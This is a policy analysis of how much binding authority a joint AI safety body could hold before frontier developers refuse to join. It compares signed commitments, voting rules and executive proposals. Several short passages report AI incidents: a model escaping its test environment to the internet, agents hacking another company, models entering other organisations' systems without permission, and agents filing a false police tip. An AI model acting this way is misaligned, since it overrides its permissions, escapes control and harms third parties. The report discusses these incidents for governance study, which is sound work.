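# How much authority a joint AI safety body can hold before companies refuse to join

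## What a joint safety body is and what powers it can hold

A joint safety body is an organisation that advises on, sets, checks or enforces safety rules for several competing AI developers at once. Either the developers or a government may found it. Other industries have similar bodies. Brokerage firms in the United States, for example, belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its own members. Three developers hope to launch a counterpart for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

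A developer that joins such a body takes a commercial risk. If its new model is ready for release and the body requires six more weeks of testing, the developer has to wait. It may also have to admit inspectors to unreleased systems, or stop a training run halfway and write off the computing time. A rival outside the body doesn't have to do any of this, and can spend the six weeks signing up customers. But a body that could never impose these burdens could not hold back a dangerous model. The question is how much decision-making power a joint body can hold before developers ignore its decisions, leave, or refuse to join.

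### Six levels of authority

The scale below ranks a body by the strongest power it holds. We made it for this report to compare AI arrangements with older institutions, and the levels could reasonably be divided differently.

| Level | Strongest power | What a member has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share information | Telling others about incidents and risks |
| 2 | Advise | Hearing recommendations that it may decline |
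| 3 | Set standards | A common written yardstick, voluntary or obligatory |
| 4 | Test or inspect | Outsiders examining its models or its controls |
| 5 | Approve or block | Waiting for permission to train or release |
| 6 | Penalise or expel | Fines, lost benefits or removal for breaking rules |

The nearest AI example of level 1 is the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding declaration by governments and AI companies under French leadership. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes plans for early warnings of serious incidents and a public repository of risk assessments. The classification is debatable. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies also agreed to permit some independent testing, which would put the declaration at a higher level, but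 adds that enforcement remains unclear.

The Dumfries House Principles fit level 2. King Charles III launched these ten principles for AI before technology executives in December 2026. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles but none has formally signed them, and that the text contains no enforcement or reporting requirement. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would fit level 3, setting standards for testing, incident reports and auditors.

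An example at level 4 is an accord between the White House and six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. Each company hires its own auditor, which is a weaker arrangement than having a joint body appoint an inspector.

None of these arrangements reaches level 5. A hypothetical example of level 5 is a developer submitting a finished model to a board, which studies the test results, and the developer cannot release the model until the board agrees. The example for level 6 is a proposed regulator in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety duties for frontier developers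 and create a regulator to enforce them with "significant penalties". That regulator would be part of one state rather than a body of developers, and the government has not yet published draft legislation.

Members of a consultative body may decline to follow its conclusions, while a binding body's decisions oblige all its members, including those that opposed them. Levels 1 and 2 are consultative, and so is level 3 as long as its standards stay voluntary. Level 4 can be either, because a developer might invite testers in and remain free to ignore what they find. Hooghe (2017), in *International Authority*, defines political authority as the power to make collective decisions on the basis of "a recognized obligation to obey". By that definition a purely consultative body has no authority, so the scale's name uses the word more loosely than scholars do.

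### Obligation, precision and delegation

Two bodies at the same level can differ a great deal in how firmly they hold their members. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separate three dimensions along which an international arrangement can be more or less like law:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
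- Delegation is how far the parties have given third parties authority to apply and interpret the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

An agreement can be strong on any one of three features and weak on the others: how binding it is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to someone other than its parties. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone else. Agenda 21, a programme on environment and development that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is highly detailed but has no legal force. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three.

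Drafters have many ways to soften an obligation without removing it. They can require a party to "endeavor" to do something, as the articles of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do. They can allow reservations, by which a state exempts itself from particular provisions. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Developers might ask for a similar clause in case a rival outside the body is about to release a far stronger model. The White House accord already mixes soft and firmer wording. According to CNA, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, but they "committed" to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by the same date.

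For a developer deciding whether to join, the effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. The rule leaves members free if they interpret it themselves, but if they delegate interpretation to an independent panel, the vagueness gives the panel power. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the European Economic Community's competition rules, which were mostly imprecise when states agreed to them and which the European courts and the Commission then developed into a rich body of law. The United States seems to have had this danger in mind in 1998 when, during negotiations over an international criminal court, it pressed for precise definitions of each offence to avoid a broad delegation. A duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" would constrain an AI developer little if it assessed itself, but might stop a product launch if someone else made the assessment.

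None of the three dimensions measures how demanding a rule is. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean ten below their usual speed. An instruction to drive slowly will slow them more than a precise limit of 55. Similarly, a declaration without legal force can contain the same requirements as a treaty, word for word.

The framework concerns states, whose obligations come from international law. A company's obligations would come from a statute, a contract or the body's membership rules, and a domestic court could enforce any of these. Strong obligations are therefore probably easier to establish among companies than among states, provided the companies agree to them.

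### Decision rules

A body's powers also depend on who has to agree before it can use them. Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member objects. A veto lets one member block a decision, and either all members or only a few may hold one. A simple majority needs more than half of the votes. A qualified majority needs a larger share or has to meet several conditions at once. The Council of the European Union usually needs the support of 55 to 72 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The United Nations Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no objection from its permanent members. Votes can also carry different weights. Changes to the IMF's articles need 85 per cent of weighted votes, and the United States alone holds enough to block them. These thresholds come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting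 structures* (2026), a self-described rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, say the difficulty is designing a rule that allows efficient collective decisions and still protects members' legitimate interests. Requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach but lowers each member's risk of losing an important vote. Forethought concludes that states readily accept unanimity but can do little under it, while majority rule gets more done but discourages states from joining if they expect to be in the minority.

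For this reason a strong power that any member can veto can be weaker than a modest power used by majority vote. Suppose five developers could form one of two bodies. The first can block any release (level 5), but only by consensus. The second can only order an outside test (level 4), but needs just three votes. Assume that the developer whose model is under review always votes against action, and that each of the other four independently supports it with a probability of 80 per cent. The first body then never blocks a release, because the developer under review votes against it, while the second orders a test about 82 per cent of the time. If that developer had no vote, the first body would still act only 41 per cent of the time, because all four others would have to agree. These probabilities are invented, but the consensus body would never act whatever they were, as long as the developer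 under review kept its vote.

*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation to an independent body, such as a secretariat, from pooling, in which members decide jointly and may give up their vetoes. Across 72 organisations in 2010, Hooghe and Marks found almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization pools a great deal, with simple majority votes in its assembly and council, but its staff of about 300 has little independent power. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has a secretariat that drafts legislation and can take member states to court, but those states can veto final decisions. Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with a broader remit delegate more and pool less. If that pattern carries over to companies, they would accept majority voting more readily in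 a body that deals only with, say, tests for dangerous capabilities than in one with a general mandate over AI safety.

A developer that delegates authority to independent staff runs the risk that they may pursue their own agenda. If it pools authority with other members, they may outvote it, and in a joint AI body those members are its competitors, some of whom might profit from its delay.

Losing a vote affects a member only if it then follows the decision. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* assumes that no outside party can force a sovereign state to do so, and finds that unanimity is then the best voting rule in a wide range of cases. That argument for unanimity is weaker where courts can enforce a membership contract.

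The same considerations separate intergovernmental from supranational arrangements. In an intergovernmental organisation, each member state keeps the final say, usually through consensus or a veto. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation is purely intergovernmental. It takes all decisions by consensus, and its conventions bind only the members that ratify them. A supranational body can bind a member state to a particular decision without that state's consent, because the state accepted this power when it accepted the founding treaty. One organisation can combine the two. In the Council of the European Union, a qualified majority can bind a dissenting government on many subjects, but tax and security require unanimity. For a company, the nearest equivalent to supranational authority is a contract in which it agrees in advance to accept decisions that it may later vote against.

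### Joining, staying and complying

Depth is how far an agreement requires members to depart from what they would have done anyway. If every developer already tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, a rule requiring such tests has almost no depth, even if violations bring heavy fines. Depth is therefore separate from authority, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A company that stays out of a powerful body may object to its power, or only to the expense of following the rules it expects the body to write.

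Participation is how many of the actors that matter join and stay. A body with ten small developers but not the market leader would have poor participation. Compliance is whether members follow the rules. High compliance is weak evidence of restraint unless the depth of the rules is also known, because shallow rules are easy to follow.

An outside option is what an actor gets by staying out or leaving. Under the Australian plan it would be unattractive, because a developer that rejected the rules would lose the Australian market. A developer that stays out of a voluntary association may lose nothing and keep its freedom to release when it likes. It can also free ride, enjoying the safety that others' restraint produces without sharing the burden. If the members' caution prevents an accident that would have turned the public against AI in general, the non-member gains as much as they do. Hooghe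 and Marks recall the economist Mancur Olson's argument that larger groups fall further short of supplying such shared goods. By that reasoning, the small number of frontier developers is an advantage. The most common remedy for free riding is a members-only benefit, which the body can deny to outsiders, such as market access, insurance or shared threat information. Such a benefit may let a body ask for more depth before participation falls.

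Companies can show unwillingness in four ways:

- They may not join. Google and Meta were absent from the first signatories of the Paris call, according to BetaKit, though the declaration remains open to them.
- They may join with reservations. A developer could accept outside testing, for instance, but exempt the models that it uses only internally.
- They may leave. Many treaties allow this after a period of notice, and a private body would presumably have to offer something similar.
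- They may stay without complying, which attracts no attention until somebody checks.

A list of members shows only which companies never joined and which left. Finding reservations requires reading the terms, and finding non-compliance requires inspections, which a body at level 1 or 2 cannot carry out. Such a body can therefore keep a full membership while having little effect on anyone. Vetoes make the list even less informative, because a member that can block every decision it dislikes has no reason to leave.

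### Kinds of evidence

No joint body has yet held binding power over frontier developers, so any estimate of the point at which they would refuse to join has to rest on other cases. The closest evidence is the commitments that these same companies have signed or declined to sign, but those mostly concern modest powers. Company leaders have spoken about stronger powers, but a public statement commits them to little, and an executive can safely endorse a binding regime that looks unlikely to be created.

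Self-regulation in other industries involves real firms with competitors and, in some cases, real penalties. But a government often backs the private body and can compel membership, and AI developers planning a body without government oversight would lack that support. Formal theory explains why members might join or leave under given incentives, but its relevance depends on whether AI developers face those incentives. Unlike historical cases, laboratory experiments can vary only the body's authority and observe what people do, but the participants play for small sums and have no shareholders.

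Statistical studies of treaties cover far more cases, but states choose a treaty's terms partly based on who will sign, so a correlation between strict terms and low membership may not mean that one caused the other. The history of intergovernmental bodies is the best source on what members do in the years after they lose a vote. It is also the least similar to the AI case, because there is usually a court that can compel a company to follow a decision, but rarely one that can compel a state.

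## What AI companies have signed and who stayed out

Since 2023, AI developers have had seven main opportunities to accept common safety rules or outside testing. Five developers matter most here because they compete to build frontier models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Some later documents list xAI, Elon Musk's company, as SpaceX or SpaceXAI. Six of the seven arrangements have a public list of participants, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on all six. Meta and xAI have been more selective, so most of the evidence about refusal comes from them.

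### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes recommended practices, for instance on testing models for biological risks, but members may disregard them, which puts the Forum at level 2.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. If one developer discovers a way around its safeguards that probably works on other models too, it can warn the rest. Only members get this information, and losing it is the main disadvantage of leaving. The agreement doesn't oblige anyone to delay or change a model.

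xAI has nevertheless stayed out. In July 2026 TechCentral called it the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. The burden of the Forum's authority can hardly be the reason, since the Forum has so little. Musk's long quarrel with OpenAI, which he co-founded and later sued, may have more to do with it, though that is a guess.

### Pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies to announce voluntary commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed later, bringing the total to sixteen. xAI, which had launched publicly only in July 2023, was not among them.

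The companies promised, among other things, that their own staff and outsiders would "red-team" their models, meaning attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour. But the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than its best competitor's without being bound by those promises. The commitments were to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. They were a voluntary standard (level 3), and a company that abandoned them risked only bad publicity.

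The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further on paper. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. All five leading developers signed, as did companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China. Four more companies joined later.

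Under the Seoul text's promise not to deploy, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. Nobody outside the company can block a deployment, so the promise falls short of level 5. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the Seoul text involves no delegation. It is another voluntary standard, and the penalty for abandoning it is again bad publicity.

### The EU code of practice

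The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, whose developers have to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

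Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show that they comply with the law by following the code. Other companies have to show it some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is therefore at level 3, backed by a level 6 regulator. A company that withdrew from the code would still have the same legal duties unless it kept its models off the European market.

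The European Commission's August 2025 list showed that more than twenty companies had signed the full EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many small European firms. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

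### Government testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024. In May 2026 they renegotiated their agreements, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to models before public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, including some of unreleased models. Government staff examine the models, which is level 4, but developers can still release them whatever the staff find. Tom's Hardware describes the five companies as every major American frontier lab, although they don't include Meta.

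President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026. His executive order, which appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns models with advanced abilities in hacking and cyber defence. It works in three steps:

- Officials develop a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
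- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and the two sides choose together which partners get early access.

The relevant section also says it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so the order is below level 5.

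Some industry officials pushed for a shorter access period even though companies could decline to take part. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and these officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final period is 30 days. This suggests that the officials expected companies to take part, or feared that the voluntary period would later become compulsory.

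No list of participants exists. The administration finished the detailed framework by August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies don't have to say whether they have taken part, and that neither they nor the government have to publish the results. OpenAI has said it submitted a model called Astra. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a briefing on 4 August, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds Google. Attendance doesn't show that a company later submitted a model.

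This secrecy lets a developer leave with almost no consequences. It can stop submitting models under the June order without anybody outside the government noticing, whereas a developer that drops out of a public agreement has to explain itself to customers and journalists. The secrecy also makes joining harder for companies with less access to officials. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. Companies that had no briefing faced what Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* calls a complicated choice about opting in, and some may stay out because they don't know what they would be accepting.

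### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia are the signatories. The document is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

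- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including its potential use in cyber, biological and chemical attacks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

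On paper, the outside auditor brings the accord to level 4. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the text doesn't specify a common testing method for the companies' separate auditors. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Those meetings could develop into a joint body, although three of the companies are already planning a separate Standards Authority.

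Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*, the accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, so a signatory that broke its promises would face only political, investor and reputational pressure. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the 2023 commitments had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks.

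Amazon, Microsoft and the software company Palantir are not among the signatories. Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, attended the meeting, as Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports. The three companies' absence from the list doesn't show that they refused, because they may not have been asked to sign.

The accord became somewhat more precise on 3 December, when officials met all six companies and set the December and January deadlines for auditors, minimum standards and board reviews. According to Reuters, each company was also to form its internal team and announce a process for introducing internal controls by 31 December 2026. No signatory had left by the 3 December meeting, nine weeks after signing. This is only weak evidence that companies would tolerate tighter rules, because the deadlines fix when each company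 must have standards but let it decide what they contain.

### Who signed what

The table sets the seven arrangements side by side.

| Arrangement | What participants accept | Level | Cost of leaving | Participants | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Shared warnings, recommended practices | 2 | Loss of shared threat information | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Joined in 2024 | Outside |
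| White House commitments (2023) | Red-teaming, information sharing, security | 3, voluntary | Bad publicity | 16 companies | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework with self-set limits | 3, voluntary | Bad publicity | 16 companies, later 20 | Signed | Signed |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Detailed methods for obeying the AI Act | 3, voluntary, with fines under the Act | More scrutiny; legal duties remain | More than 20 companies (August 2025) | Refused | Signed one chapter of three |
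| CAISI agreements (May 2026) | Government tests before release | 4, voluntary | Probably goodwill in Washington | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Not named | Signed |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Government access for up to 30 days | 4, voluntary | Almost none, since participation can stay secret | No public list; OpenAI says it took part | Attended the briefing | Not known |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an auditor, a board committee | 4, with self-chosen auditors | Bad publicity | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Signed | Signed |

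The number of companies in each arrangement mostly reflects who was eligible, so it is a poor test of whether authority drives companies away. The EU code, the only arrangement backed by fines, has more than twenty signatories, but it is open even to small firms with a general-purpose model. The Forum, which has the least power, has six members and admits only companies that build frontier models.

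Counting only the five leading developers gives a fairer comparison. Four are in the Forum, four made the 2023 commitments, and all five signed in Seoul. Three signed the whole EU code, and xAI signed part of it. Four have CAISI agreements, and all five signed the accord. Participation under the June order is secret, so it can't be counted. Participation doesn't fall as the level rises, because more of the five signed the accord, at level 4, than joined the Forum, at level 2.

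In both texts that all five companies signed, the companies keep some control over how they are judged. Each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments and picks its own auditor under the accord. The EU code and the CAISI agreements bring in a government examiner whom the company didn't choose, and Meta has signed neither. This suggests that companies may care more about who judges them than about the judge's formal powers. That explanation is based on these same few cases, so they can't be used to test it. Two cases also don't fit it. xAI stays out of the Forum, which judges nobody, and Google and Meta were not among the first signatories of the non-binding Paris call.

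Meta's record is fairly consistent with a dislike of outside examiners. It signed in 2023, joined the Forum and signed in Seoul. It then refused the EU code and didn't appear among the companies with CAISI agreements, but it later signed the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, publicly praised the accord's "multiple layers of audits and reviews". He was presumably more comfortable with auditors that Meta would hire.

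xAI's choices run almost the other way. It has stayed out of a forum where competitors exchange warnings, yet it agreed to government testing and accepted the safety chapter of the EU code, which is the part with the heaviest duties for a frontier developer. For xAI the company's competitors seem to be a bigger obstacle than a regulator. A joint body that the other developers ran might therefore find xAI harder to recruit than one under a government, even if both had the same powers.

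### Other explanations for the pattern

With only five companies to compare, one chief executive's decision can change the conclusion. If Musk had no quarrel with OpenAI and had joined the Forum, all five developers would be members, and weak authority would look more attractive to companies than it does now. Musk and Zuckerberg also have unusual control over their companies, so their choices may be a poor guide to how a more conventional board would decide.

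Government pressure makes it hard to treat the American signatures as free choices. The CAISI agreements came one day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews, according to Tom's Hardware. In March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. According to TechCentral, the commerce secretary placed two Anthropic models under export controls in June, days after their launch. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide and restored access two weeks later. Every company invited to sign the accord in September knew that the government could restrict its products in this way.

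The pressure continued after the signing. The FTC announced an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the new federal group that deals with AI companies. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to a police website. The White House said that notifying the government of such incidents was "not optional", although the accord's four layers contain no duty to do so. Officials were treating Anthropic, a voluntary signatory, as though it had obligations beyond those it had signed.

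Companies may also sign a mild agreement to avoid a stricter law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress can't agree on. If a company expects that refusing to sign will strengthen the case for a law, it can't count on carrying on as before. A full list of signatories would then reflect fear of legislation as much as support for the accord.

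Meta's stated reasons for refusing to sign the EU code were about legal scope, although the refusal looks like the clearest case of a company rejecting authority. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI praised the safety aims but objected to the copyright rules as overreach. Companies have an interest in presenting their objections as legal ones, since openly opposing inspection would draw criticism. Still, xAI backed up its stated support for the safety aims by signing the safety chapter, which Meta could also have signed.

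The AI Act still binds Meta even though it refused to sign the code, and Meta hasn't abandoned its European business. But a company can stay in a market and withhold some of its products. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union because of unpredictable regulation there. Its main dispute then was over data protection, but withholding products would work equally well against a safety rule. A binding body tied to one market could keep every large company as a member and still lose some of their products.

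Signatures are also hard to interpret because companies help write what they later sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on the draft framework for the June order, and the access period in the order itself fell from 90 days to 30. If officials soften a text until the important companies accept it, the signatures mainly show that officials correctly judged their limits. Most texts that companies would have refused never reached them in final form.

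### Whether signatories kept their promises

The most systematic check of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

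Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The study scored public disclosures, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private, so a zero doesn't mean its weights were unprotected. A low score does mean that outsiders couldn't confirm compliance, and a consultative body without inspectors would have little way to distinguish that from noncompliance.

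The scores also don't measure what the commitments caused. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that companies may have done some of this work without any pledge. OpenAI, for example, had used outside red-teamers on GPT-4 before the White House asked for it. If a commitment only described what a company already did, it required no change.

In November 2024, after Trump's election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would continue to honour the commitments. Only some, including Inflection, said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, though that doesn't show they had stopped complying. The episode illustrates how a voluntary arrangement can weaken without any company withdrawing. The administration that had collected the commitments was about to leave office, and nobody else had the job of asking companies about them.

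The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish a document by a set date. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so 60 per cent of the twenty signatories had published a policy, the most visible of their promises. The twelve include all five leading developers, although xAI had only a draft when the deadline passed. Many of the other eight signatories had less capable models and would rarely need such a policy.

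Companies find it harder to follow a safety policy when a launch is due than to publish one. In August 2025, *Time* reported on a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments. No third party had the authority to decide whether Google had kept its promises, and the company faced few consequences beyond the criticism.

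Compliance with the White House accord is just as hard to judge. When the Associated Press asked signatories what they had done since signing, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta pointed to updated standards for training and release, and Google pointed to a post by its chief executive. Nvidia and xAI didn't reply. The White House didn't directly answer how it would monitor the companies. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies can put pressure on evaluators they employ or hire.

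Nobody is responsible for ruling on breaches either. The signatories promised to ensure that their models don't gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed testing incidents. Those incidents came before the accord. If one happened now, it might count as a breach, or as proof that the monitoring had worked because the company found and disclosed it, and each signatory could choose the interpretation that made it look better.

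### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Companies also make promises without a joint body. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it must have in place. Early versions committed the company to pausing if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards available. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

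How much a developer loses by pausing depends on the size of its lead. A developer that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead when it resumes. If its lead is only two weeks, the same pause puts it a month behind, and its customers can switch to a competitor that may have weaker safeguards. The developer has then lost its lead without making the world's most advanced model any safer.

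Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its restraint conditional. In April 2025 it added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Two of the companies most willing to sign joint texts therefore have safety rules that depend on what their rivals do. This supports the case for a binding body, since a pause that applied to every leading developer at once would not change which of them was ahead. But if one strong competitor stayed out, the body's members would have the same reason to keep going as Anthropic has now.

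In September 2026, however, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one of them escaped its testing environment and reached the open internet. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also decided against releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't met its safety requirements. No joint body ordered either step, and OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors to stop too.

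But OpenAI chose when to stop and kept control over when to restart. It also had strong reasons to stop. In July its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and it soon faced a class-action lawsuit over the attack. A joint body would sometimes have to demand a pause before anything had gone wrong, from a developer convinced its model was safe.

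## What company leaders and governments say they would accept

No agreement that AI developers have signed lets an outsider stop a release, but the chief executives of three developers have proposed bodies that could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the US government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes that they set out these ideas within about five weeks in June and July 2026. Their companies have since begun planning a joint body, but based on the known details, it would have much less power than any of the three proposed.

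### Hassabis: a voluntary review that could become compulsory

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis asks the United States to set up a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for brokerage firms. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. This could apply to models from any country, whether closed or open (with weights anyone can download). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

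At first, developers would voluntarily share a frontier-class model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The proposal therefore moves from level 4 (consultative) to level 5 (binding).

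Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. A developer could join for a voluntary review and find a year later that it needed the body's permission to release anything. It might not mind if its rivals needed permission too, but it would have to join before knowing when the tests would become compulsory or whether it would have a vote on the decision.

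Developers would also gradually lose influence over the tests. The body would first write tests in consultation with the companies, then develop "held-out" tests that the companies couldn't see in advance. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them without making it any safer.

Hassabis's essay says that if the situation became serious enough, the framework could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development" among the leading developers. This is the strongest power in the essay, but it gets only half a sentence, and Hassabis doesn't say who would call for the slowdown or whether a developer could refuse. If developers could refuse, the body would only be giving advice (level 2). A binding slowdown would give the body control over training as well as release, which is the most demanding form of level 5.

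In his essay, Hassabis says only that the board "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority. He has not proposed a voting rule, so it is unclear whether that majority could block a release on its own. If six of eleven members were independent, they could do so under simple majority voting, even if every company objected. If blocking needed eight votes, they would have to persuade two of the other five members.

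### Amodei: a federal agency with the power to block

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes binding rules from the start. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

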